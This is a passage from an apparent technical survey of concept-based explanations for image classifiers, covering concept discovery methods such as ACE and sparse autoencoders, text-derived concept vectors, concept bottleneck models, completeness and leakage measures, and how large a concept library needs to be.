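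### Whether people recognise the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images, five from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

In another test, people saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

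These results are strong evidence that the clusters are coherent, but much weaker evidence that they have clear names. People can easily see that a tyre doesn't belong with five faces without deciding whether the concept is "face" or "person". The odd-one-out test would be harder if the sixth image came from the most similar cluster. Accuracy fell sharply when Laina and colleagues made that change in the study described earlier.

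*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) repeated these tests for another discovery method, also with 30 people. All 30 gave accurate labels to the concepts they saw, although the segments were small. This is compatible with the disagreement over "face" and "person", because an accurate label can still be broader or narrower than the concept.

### Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

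ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, but a piece of an image can show several concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe ACE and its successors as versions of the same calculation:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of A holds the activations of one image or piece of an image. Each row of D is a concept direction, and Z records how much of each concept every image contains. The algorithm looks for the Z and D that reproduce A most closely, and the methods differ in what they allow:

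| Method | Constraint | Result for one image or segment |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | each row of Z selects one concept | membership of a single cluster |
| CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues | Z and D contain no negative numbers | a mixture of concepts in different amounts |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes Z, with few entries above zero | a few concepts from a long list |

Suppose the direction for stripes is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for grass is (0, 3, 1). A segment that shows a striped animal on grass has activations (2, 3, 2), the sum of the two directions. CRAFT can record both concepts, but ACE assigns the segment only to the nearer centre, which is grass, and so does not record the stripes.

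CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, in which concepts can add to one another but not cancel. A later method, UCBM, applies the same factorisation to cropped images of each class. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its comparison methods.

A sparse autoencoder learns to compress activations into a short list of active concepts and to rebuild them from that list. In a common version, with a for the activations of one image or patch,

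z = TopK(aW + b), and the reconstruction is zD

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring the reconstruction close to a. The autoencoder that Stammer and colleagues use has 8,192 concepts for a layer of 512 activations, but at most 12 are active for any image patch.

Many sets of concepts can reproduce the same activations. For example, a red circle might have activations (1, 0), a blue triangle (0, 1) and a red triangle (1, 1). If two concepts may be active at once (K = 2), "red" and "triangle" reproduce the activations of all three images. If only one may be active (K = 1), the autoencoder needs a third concept for "red triangle". Both solutions are exact, and the choice between them depends on K, not on the network.

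Rocchi and colleagues note that real autoencoders are unstable: small changes in sparsity, the number of concepts or the training schedule give very different concepts with similar reconstruction errors. Someone who finds a "red triangle" concept should therefore check whether it reappears under other settings before concluding that the network treats red triangles as a unit.

### Turning a discovery into example images

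An ACE cluster provides positive examples but no negatives. If the negatives are random photographs, the CAV also represents the blur from enlarging the segments, as described earlier for crops. Suppose one activation responds to asphalt and another to this blur. If the asphalt segments average (3, 2) and random photographs average (0, 0), the unit CAV is (0.83, 0.55), which has a large blur component. If the negatives are instead random segments, enlarged in the same way and averaging (0, 2), the unit CAV is (1, 0).

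Segments from the other clusters of the same class can also serve as negatives, and they cancel whatever all pictures of the class share. But the resulting vector is a relative CAV, with the limits described earlier. Some of these segments also contain the concept, so someone has to remove them from the negatives. This happens because ACE cuts up each image three times, so the same strip of asphalt can lie in a small segment of its own and in a large one that ends up in the "wheel" cluster.

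Factorisation and sparse autoencoders produce a concept's direction without negative examples, but a researcher needs images to explain another network with the same concept. The positives are usually the images with the largest amounts of the concept. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) shows each concept as a few crops that activate it most strongly. Such crops are extreme examples, so a library should also include some with moderate amounts. Images that don't activate the concept can serve as negatives once someone has checked them, because the concept may still be present.

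Roberts and colleagues tested their directions on collages of four small pictures whose contents they knew. They took two collages that differed in some of their pictures and swapped the differing concepts by adding and subtracting vectors. If the directions were right, each collage would take the other's place and the similarity score would stay the same. The score typically stayed within about 10% of its original value. This is good evidence that the directions can capture known content, but each of the ten concepts was always represented by the same picture, so a direction only had to capture one particular photograph of a dog, for example, rather than dogs in general.

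### Comparing discovered and human-defined concepts

Rocchi and colleagues also measured how well sparse autoencoders recover concepts that people have defined. All the vectors that one can make by adding positive amounts of a set of concept directions form a cone. If a human-defined direction lies in the cone of discovered ones, some mixture of discovered concepts reproduces it. To find a short mixture, they minimise

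‖v − αD‖² + λ|α|₁, with no negative numbers in α

Here v is the human-defined direction, D contains the discovered directions, and α gives the amount of each. The human-defined directions came from a concept bottleneck model. As a check, the researchers compared a trained autoencoder with one whose weights were still random. These are the results for a ResNet-50 network on the CUB bird photographs:

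| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: how much of the human-defined directions the mixtures reproduce | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| R²: how well all discovered concepts together predict the human concept scores | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| F1: overlap between the most active concepts on the same picture | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average correlation between discovered and human concepts | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The random autoencoder has the highest coverage because its directions are spread so widely that some mixture of them comes close to almost any vector. Its R² is also high, for much the same reason that random concept vectors can support an accurate classifier. Coverage and R² alone are therefore poor evidence of meaningful concepts.

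The trained autoencoder does better, but an F1 of 0.09 means that its most active concepts on a bird picture rarely match the most active human ones. The R² of 0.96 shows that nearly all the information about the human concepts is there, but divided up differently. A bird's "hooked beak" might be spread over a dozen discovered concepts, each of which also responds to something else.

On ImageNet, training made a bigger difference. R² was 0.71 for the trained autoencoder and 0.32 for the random one, and the average correlation was 0.21 compared with 0.10. Rocchi and colleagues treat the human concepts as a partial reference, since a network may well represent things that no labeller listed. Poor agreement with the human concepts makes a discovered concept harder for a person to use, but doesn't make it wrong.

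### Naming what an algorithm found

Lee and colleagues point out that ACE's clusters have no labels, so someone has to inspect them by hand. They also describe an automatic alternative, CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect takes the images that most strongly activate a unit of the network, compares them with 20,000 common English words using the vision-language model CLIP, and returns the closest word. It returns a word even if none fits, and it uses only the strongest examples, which don't show where the concept ends.

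*AnyBottle* names far fewer concepts and puts more effort into each name. Stammer and colleagues start with the 8,192 concepts of their sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same image features. In each round, they predict the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the concepts chosen so far, then add the concept that best accounts for the remaining error. They consider only concepts active in parts of the image that the teacher uses and the current selection misses. For Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, this method selected about 34 concepts.

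An AI agent then names each concept. It sees the 15 images that activate the concept most, then writes and runs experiments. It can generate or edit images to test an idea, for example by changing an object's colour but not its shape. After at most 25 rounds, it gives a label, a description and its confidence.

Even so, the agent named one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it seem to show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues think the concept is consistent and represents a mechanical fixture with a handle, so the name is too specific. A user who reads that the network recognised a chainsaw by its fuel nozzle will look for a petrol station in the training images instead of noticing that the network responds to handles.

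This example shows that automatic naming can miss a boundary even with 15 strong images and a series of experiments. One wrong name isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Stammer and colleagues leave systematic checking of the names to future work. In the study by Hill and colleagues, described earlier, volunteers also often rejected automatically chosen names.

A researcher can test a discovered concept's name by collecting new pictures to match it. For "fuel nozzle", these would show different kinds of fuel nozzles, along with close negatives such as chainsaw handles, drills and door handles. If the discovered direction responds to all of them, "handle" is a better name. Training a new vector to separate the nozzles from the handles would produce a valid concept of a fuel nozzle, but not the one the algorithm found.

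### Text as a concept vector

Proposing a concept starts with its name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of common-sense relations. For each class, they collected what it has, what it is, what it is part of, its properties and what it is made of. For a cat, this gives concepts such as whiskers and sharp claws.

They then used CLIP to turn the names into vectors. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and words in the same space, so the text encoder's output for "stripes" can serve directly as a concept vector. With f(x) for the picture's vector and c for the text vector, the concept score is

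(f(x) · c) / ‖c‖²

This takes no example images at all. The table shows how accurately concept bottleneck models built in this way classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes:

| Source of the concept vectors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.833 (206 concepts) | 0.600 (527 concepts) |
| Labelled images | 0.777 (170 concepts) | 0.520 (170 concepts) |
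| Original model, without concepts | 0.888 | 0.701 |

The text concepts did better, but that doesn't mean the word "stripes" gives a better vector than pictures of stripes. On CIFAR-100 there were three times as many text concepts as labelled ones, and on both datasets the text concepts were chosen for the classes, while the 170 labelled concepts were the general list for everyday photographs. A fair test would use the same concept names for both methods. Class accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a vector represents its concept, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed.

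Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil on a skin lesion. A library of dermatology concepts therefore still needs labelled images. Text vectors also work only if the network being explained shares an embedding space with a text encoder, as CLIP's own image encoder does. Because they are made without negative examples, they don't come with the threshold that a conceptual counterfactual explanation needs for deciding whether a picture shows the concept.

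### Carrying a text concept into another network

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, use a vision-language model to produce concept vectors for networks that can't read text. The method needs a pool of unlabelled images, called probe images:

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between the concept's description and every probe image.
2. Run the same images through the network to be explained.
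3. Adjust a vector in that network until its cosine similarity with each image's activations matches CLIP's score for the image.

If CLIP gives a zebra a high score for "stripes" and a plain horse a low one, the vector is trained to do the same. Graded scores also contain more information than yes-or-no labels.

The two models' scores have different ranges, so before the matching, Huang and colleagues rescale CLIP's scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as the other network's similarities. For example, CLIP's scores might average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the other network's similarities average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.24, which is two standard deviations above average, would then become 0.80. Huang and colleagues also average the text vectors of several descriptions, such as "a bright photo" and "a cropped photo" of the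 concept.

A third addition gives more weight to probe images whose similarity to the concept's positive examples is steady. This step requires labelled positives, so the full method relies more on example images than the basic one does.

Huang and colleagues report better concept vectors than earlier methods for nine network architectures. They judge the vectors by their accuracy on labelled concept images and by whether each concept's vector points in the same direction as the gradient of a class with a similar name. The second measure is reliable only if the network uses the concepts one would expect. If a network recognises zebras by their legs, a correct vector for stripes would get a low score.

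The vector also inherits CLIP's systematic mistakes, as do vectors trained on CLIP's labels. A quick check is to look at the probe images with the highest and lowest scores. Once someone has removed the errors, the remaining images can go into a library as positives and negatives and be reused without CLIP.

### Language-model lists and object detectors

Most recent methods for proposing concepts get the concept names from a language model. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to list concepts for each class, then use an object detector, OWLv2, to search for them in the training images. An image counts as a positive example of a concept if the detector finds that concept with enough confidence. The detector also draws a box around what it found, so a researcher can quickly check the label or cut out the region.

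The negatives are less reliable. Shi and colleagues run the detector only for the concepts listed for the image's own class and count all other concepts as absent. If the language model lists "wheels" for buses but omits them for fire engines, every fire engine becomes a negative example of wheels, and the concept's labels partly encode the class. To use such labels in a library, a researcher should run the detector for every concept on every image, or at least on the intended negatives. Detector labels, like the SAM 3 data, also leave out blur and other qualities that have no outline.

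### Libraries revised in rounds

A language model given only class names has no information about which concepts a vision model can recognise. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ESCHER, a system that revises its concepts using feedback. ESCHER starts with a language model's concepts for every class and classifies images using CLIP's scores for those concepts. It then looks for pairs of classes that often get high scores on the same images, and prompts the language model for new concepts that would distinguish them. The prompt includes earlier suggestions for the pair and how well they worked. In the main experiments, ESCHER ran for 60 rounds with up to 50 pairs in each.

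The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Version | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 84.48 | 63.26 | 86.84 |
| Longer list, no feedback | 86.91 | 66.09 | 86.84 |
| Random class pairs, no history | 86.76 | 82.41 | 88.12 |
| Confused class pairs, no history | 86.73 | 81.58 | 88.09 |
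| Full system | 89.63 | 83.17 | 93.76 |

On the bird photographs, the full system gained 20 points, while choosing pairs at random gained 19. Asking what distinguishes two species seems to produce much better concepts than asking what one species looks like, whether or not CLIP had confused the two. Without the history, choosing the confused pairs was no better than choosing at random. These results support the claim by Sehgal and colleagues that the critic's feedback is essential, but only when the feedback is combined with the history, and mainly for cars and CIFAR-100.

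The starting accuracy of 63.26% for birds is also oddly low. With a smaller image model and another language model, the same starting method reached 70.90%, and ESCHER raised it by only six points. When the classifier had 8 or 16 labelled images per class, ESCHER changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

All these figures measure how well the concepts separate classes, which doesn't guarantee that the concepts are visible in an image. The paper's example of a ring-necked pheasant includes the concept "teetering walking motion", which a still photograph can't show. CLIP returns a score for it anyway, and that score may help the classifier for some unrelated reason.

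Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a language-model agent to revise the set of concepts. It deletes concepts that contribute to no class or duplicate another, and requests new ones for classes that no concept identifies. It also asks a language model whether each concept is a critical feature of a class, occasionally present in it, or unrelated to it. A concept judged unrelated can't count in favour of that class.

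This rule is sensible for building a classifier that gives reasonable explanations, but it would be a mistake when looking for faults. If a network recognises cows by the beach behind them, a language model may well label "beach" as unrelated to cows, and the rule would hide the connection the user needs to see.

### Choosing a route

Discovered concepts are usually closer to what the network represents, because they come from its own activations. But they depend on the algorithm's settings, as the red triangle example shows, and people may not be able to name them. Concepts that people choose are easier to understand and check, but the network may not represent them at all. A proposed list uses familiar words, but if nobody looks at the images, neither the network's activations nor human judgement ensures that those words are matched to the right vectors.

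Discovery is better than asking a language model when looking for a fault that nobody suspects. Asked how to recognise a basketball, a language model would probably list an orange colour, a pebbled surface and black lines, not the jerseys. ACE found the jerseys because it started from the pictures and the network. Discovery is more likely to find a rare cause if the researcher also runs it on misclassified pictures, where such a cause has a better chance of forming a cluster.

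Once a discovered concept has a tested name, the researcher can add it to the library with its own positives and matched negatives, like any other concept. If no name fits, the researcher can still show users its images under a neutral label such as "concept 12". For everyday objects and colours, text vectors and language-model lists provide a first set of candidates with little effort, and a person can check a few dozen images of each before relying on it. In medicine, where CLIP is less reliable, expert labels are still worth collecting.

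## How many concepts a library needs

With language models and discovery algorithms, a researcher can add concepts to a library almost without limit. Whether a library has enough of them depends on what it has to do:

- **Coverage:** the library contains the concepts that the network relies on.
- **Predictive sufficiency:** someone who knows only the concept scores can predict the class.
- **Readability:** a person can understand and use the resulting explanations.

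Suppose a network sorts 50 photographs of cows and 50 of camels by looking only at the ground. Five of the cows stand on sand and five of the camels on grass, so the network gets 90 photographs right. If every concept score is correct, three possible libraries compare as follows:

| Library | Covers what the network uses | Predicts the animal | Predicts the network's answer | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
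| Hump, udder | no | 100% | 90% | yes |
| Grass, sand | yes | 90% | 100% | yes |
| All four plus 500 others, all shown to the user | yes | 100% | 100% | no |

The first library predicts the animal perfectly but can't explain any of the ten mistakes. So for finding faults, how well a library predicts the network's answers, especially the wrong ones, matters more than how well it predicts the true class.

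### When the right concept is missing

Abid and colleagues tested what conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) return when coverage fails. They went back to their 20 models with planted faults, deleted the planted concept from the bank, and averaged the rank of every remaining concept over 50 mistakes per model. These are four of the results:

| Planted concept, now deleted | Top five suggestions |
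|---|---|
| Bed (with dogs) | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Snow (with dogs) | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Chair (with bears) | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Building (with elephants) | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

They say that the suggestions hint at the missing concept in almost all scenarios. But hints are easier to see for someone who already knows the answer. The first list suggests a bedroom, but the last suggests a farm more than a building. A fairer test would be to ask people who don't know the planted concept to guess it from the lists.

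Substitutes appear because concept vectors overlap. Suppose the dog score rises by 3 for each unit step along the snow direction and doesn't depend on anything else. If the vector for "mountain" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with snow, a unit step along it raises the score by 1.8. If "snow" is deleted from the library, "mountain" may be the best concept left, even though the score depends only on the snow direction. Abid and colleagues suspect that "water" and "ashcan" were suggested for skin photographs for a similar reason, since their vectors may closely resemble those of skin textures that the library lacked.

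When the library lacks "snow", a substitute such as "mountain" can still help if it prompts the user to look at the pictures again, where the snow is easy to see, but it misleads a user who acts on the name alone, for example by adding training photographs of dogs on green mountains. To check which concept is responsible, the user can test the model on dogs on mountains without snow and on dogs in snowy gardens. If the model recognises only the second group, "snow" belongs in the library. Abid and colleagues expect users to learn from experience which concepts are missing and to update the library.

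### Eight concepts or 170

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured predictive sufficiency by turning existing networks into concept bottleneck models. The figures are accuracies for the first three tasks and AUCs for the two collections of skin lesions. The "share kept" is the concept model's margin over chance divided by the original model's margin, calculated from their results:

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | Share kept |
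|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 74% |
| CUB birds | 200 | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 96% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 2 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 97% |
| ISIC skin lesions | 2 | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 74% |

The 170 general concepts did poorly on CIFAR-100 because many of its classes are similar. For example, the concept "tree" doesn't help tell its oak, maple and willow classes apart. The bird concepts, such as wing shape and eye colour, were made to distinguish species, and 112 of them were nearly enough for 200 classes.

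The number of concepts needed also depends on the number of classes. A linear classifier needs only one direction to separate two classes, but up to 99 to separate a hundred. Eight concept vectors can therefore be enough for a "malignant or benign" classifier if some combination of them comes close to that one direction.

This makes the HAM10000 result less impressive than it looks. The original network had learned to separate malignant from benign lesions in this same collection, so its activations may differ mainly by malignancy, and almost any vectors related to malignancy might recover that distinction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the eight concepts also match the original model on ISIC, but there the concepts kept only 74% of the model's margin over chance, the same share as the 170 general concepts kept on CIFAR-100.

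### The residual term

When the concepts aren't sufficient, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that uses the activations directly:

prediction = g(concept scores) + r(activations)

They train g first, freeze it, and then train the residual term r to correct the remaining errors. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.520 to 0.680 and AUC on ISIC from 0.736 to 0.801.

The objection to the residual, r, is that it lets part of the prediction bypass the concepts. Liu, Zhang and Gu argue in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* that it recovers accuracy but makes the model less interpretable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, however, report that it mostly changes predictions the concept model was unsure about, and that these changes correct mistakes. They also note that a user can remove r to see how well the model predicts from the concepts alone.

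Their reply is a better defence of the combined model's accuracy than of its explanations. The gain on CIFAR-100 means at least 16 of every 100 pictures get the right class only because of the residual. For those pictures, the concept scores alone give a wrong class, so they can't explain the right answer. The displayed concept weights are the same with or without the residual, so readers can't tell this from them.

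A residual can make editing a model less effective. In ten experiments, the training pictures of one class also contained a misleading concept, such as dogs in pictures of tables, that was absent from the test pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed that concept's weight for the class and rescaled the other weights. Accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.750 without the residual, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 with it, probably because the residual still contained information about the concept.

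A residual is still useful for building a library. The concepts fail to account for the pictures on which the residual changes the prediction, so those pictures are a good place to look for a missing concept.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned sufficiency into a score for a whole set of concepts:

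completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

To find the best accuracy, they compute how strongly each part of a picture matches each concept vector and set weak matches to zero. They then train a small network to turn these values back into activations, which the upper layers of the original network use to predict the class. A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that the concepts recover all of the network's accuracy. The "share kept" above is calculated similarly, but with a newly trained classifier in place of the network's own upper layers. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how to apply the score to concepts that users have labelled.

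A single missing concept can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if an odd number of three concepts are present, and each is present in half the pictures, independently of the others. Someone who knows only whether two of the concepts are present can't do better than guessing, because the third determines whether the total is odd. Yeh and colleagues use this example to show that adding up the importance of individual concepts isn't enough to measure completeness. Ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

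But a library can have high completeness without covering the concepts the network uses, because the formula counts correct classes instead of agreement with the network. In the cow and camel example, suppose the chosen layer also encodes humps and udders, but the upper layers don't use them. The small network could learn to produce "grass" activations whenever the "udder" score is high, and the upper layers would then predict "cow". The hump and udder library would classify every photograph correctly, so its completeness would be (1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25, higher than the score of 1 for the concepts the network uses. Replacing the true class with the network's prediction in the formula would correct this.

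Yeh and colleagues also warn that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people. They suggest that in that case the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain.

### Concept scores that reveal the class

A set of concepts can also be sufficient for the wrong reason. Suppose a model gives every gull a score of 0.91 for "wings" and every tern a score of 0.94. Both scores mean that the bird has wings, but a classifier can use the small difference to tell the species apart. The scores contain information about the class that the concept does not, which researchers call leakage.

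*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data whose concept labels contain no information about the class. A model with graded concept scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative labels.

Another check is to replace the predicted scores with the true concept labels. If the classifier uses the concepts as named, correct labels should improve its accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this substitution raised accuracy for three kinds of model but sharply lowered it for a "label-free" model, whose classifier had been using class information in the graded scores.

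*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that also works one group of concepts at a time. It ranks concepts by how closely their true labels relate to the class and starts with the least related. If predicted scores for those concepts identify the class better than the true labels do, the difference is leakage.

A library that is too small can encourage leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes leakage to insufficient concept sets, because training rewards accuracy and the classifier has to get the missing information from elsewhere. Leakage estimates in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) were also generally higher with fewer concepts.

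Adding concepts doesn't guarantee meaningful scores either. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that enough random vectors can support an accurate classifier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that the number needed grows in proportion to the number of activations in the layer, so a library of several thousand concepts can be enough for an accurate classifier regardless of what the concepts are named.

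In Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did not indicate whether the concepts described the images. Instead of a residual, their model learns extra concept vectors during training, and a language model then names each one. When they trained these vectors only for classification, accuracy was 84.60%, but GPT-4o rated almost none of the names as fitting the pictures. When they added training terms to make the vectors resemble real concepts, accuracy was 84.54%, and GPT-4o rated 46% of the names as fitting.

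### Comparing concept sets before training

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on 100 ImageNet classes with two absurd concept sets, one of random letter strings and one of words from an article about Roman law. Models using either set exceeded 85% accuracy. The models computed concept scores with one linear layer and classes with another, which together are equivalent to a single linear layer. With enough concepts, the model can therefore act as an ordinary linear classifier and ignore what the concepts mean.

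Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a nonlinear step inside the part that computes the concept scores. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts began to matter. The nonlinear step also reduced accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the model to imitate an ordinary classifier raised it to 85.6%, although they say these models still need checking for leakage.

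They also propose a way to judge a concept set before training anything. A vision-language model scores every concept for a picture, and the 100 highest scores are converted into shares p that add up to 1. The measure is their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, 4.61, if all 100 are equally strong. The results depend heavily on which vision-language model supplies the scores:

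| Concept set | ImageNet classes, SAIL | ImageNet classes, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.46 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.49 | 4.42 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.54 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts have an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to 39 equally strong concepts, while the Roman law words are equivalent to 90, so the measure clearly distinguishes the two sets. With CLIP it doesn't, and for birds the Roman law words score better than real bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues say the measure reliably separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across models, but their CLIP results contradict this. Before using the measure, it is therefore important to check that irrelevant words score worse than relevant ones.

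Even when the measure works, it shows only whether concepts stand out in the pictures, not whether the network uses them. It can help rule out unsuitable lists, but it can't establish coverage.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested readability with 125 online participants. Three groups saw pictures alongside a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the concepts they could see in each picture. The program used the ticks to compute scores for four classes, and the participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures of each class instead of concepts.

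| Explanation | Concepts in the picture recognised | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32, so they may have hurried because the task was tedious. The group with 32 concepts saw five pictures each instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

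Longer lists of concepts did not make people worse at identifying the model's prediction, so the recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on what participants said they wanted. When participants chose between simpler explanations and ones that matched more of the model's predictions, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. They had no option between 32 and 64, so 32 is not a precise threshold. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations.

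### A large library with short explanations

The limit of 32 applies to the concepts in one explanation, not to the library. CCE searches about 170 concepts, but its user might look at only the top three. Explanations have to be short enough to read, but they can only identify the cause of a mistake if the library includes it.

A user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggests that this combination works. They built models with large sets of text concepts and showed 30 volunteers only the ten concepts with the highest weights for one class. The volunteers removed those that seemed likely to mislead the model, averaging 3.65 removals in 34 seconds. Accuracy on that class rose from 0.620 to 0.719, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604. The volunteers' edits helped almost as much in models with a residual, raising accuracy from 0.642 to 0.736.

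A short explanation can leave out a lot, however. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example in which 37 concepts explain the prediction "bedroom", with weights from +4.2 for "bed" down to −0.1 for "flower". Ignoring the signs, the three largest weights make up 30% of the total and the ten largest 58%. An explanation that shows only the top few concepts should therefore include their share of the total weight.

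Larger libraries also have more near-duplicates, which can take up the few places in an explanation. For the model trained on dogs with cars, CCE sometimes ranked "bus" and "truck" as the top two concepts. Yeh and colleagues remove one concept from any pair whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95, which reduced one set from 70 concepts to 53. Concepts such as "car" and "bus" are worth keeping separate in the library, but an explanation can group them under "vehicles".

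More concepts also mean more chance findings. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will seem to matter unless the threshold is stricter. Computing time is less of a problem, since CCE takes under 0.3 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor. Collecting and checking the images takes the most work, since 170 concepts with 100 positives and 100 negatives each require up to 34,000 images.

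### When to stop adding concepts

No fixed number suits every library. A researcher can start with concepts drawn from expert suggestions and earlier mistakes, then measure how often yes-or-no concept labels predict the network's own answers on new pictures. Using these labels instead of graded scores prevents the leakage described above. The researcher then looks at the pictures where the labels predicted the wrong answer from the network, adds concepts that might explain the difference, and repeats the test. Agreement on the network's mistakes needs to be measured separately, because overall agreement can be high even when the labels predict none of a small number of mistakes.

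Agreement may level off well below 100% because of the pictures rather than the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the last layer of a scene classifier to imitate its own original predictions on pictures from two labelled datasets. Even with all the activations, the retrained layer matched only 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model a library based on each dataset can explain. If the named concepts already come close to that limit, adding more will help little, and the researcher needs pictures closer to the network's training data.

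## Reusing and sharing a concept library

Collecting and checking example images takes far more work than running them through a network, so researchers have good reason to reuse each other's libraries. They can share four things:

| What is shared | Use with a different network |
|---|---|
| Concept names and definitions | work with any network |
| Example images | work with any image network, but may not suit its task |
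| Concept vectors | work only in the layer and network they came from |
| Code | works with most networks as long as someone maintains it |

### Why a vector belongs to one network

A concept vector has one number for each activation in a layer, and the activations of two networks don't correspond. Activation 7 may respond to stripes in one network and to wheels in another, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. A vector of 512 numbers can't be used at all in a layer with 2,048 activations.

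Even two networks that behave identically can need different vectors for the same concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two networks always produce the same output scores, multiplying one network's last-layer activations by an invertible matrix and adding a constant vector gives the other's activations. A concept vector has to change along with the activations. The proof requires at least as many independent output scores as activations, so it doesn't cover a skin classifier with two classes and 512 activations.

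Computing a new vector from the same images makes this change automatically, but the explanation may still differ. In an earlier example, activations averaged (3, 1) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for plain ones, and a class had the gradient (1, 3). Suppose a second network doubles the second activation and halves the weights applied to it, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The gradient becomes (1, 1.5), and the vectors, before rescaling to length 1, are:

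| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Sensitivity along it | 2 | 2 |
| Best linear classifier | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
| Sensitivity along it | −1 | 2.5 |

With the classifier, stripes count against the class in one network and in favour of it in the other, although the two networks always make the same predictions. The difference of means avoids this problem. If activations a become Ma + t, a difference of means d becomes Md and a gradient g becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀg, so their dot product stays the same. Pahde and colleagues also found that scaling the activations to a common range first brought classifier vectors closer to the true direction. They say researchers often skip this step.

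### Carrying vectors between networks

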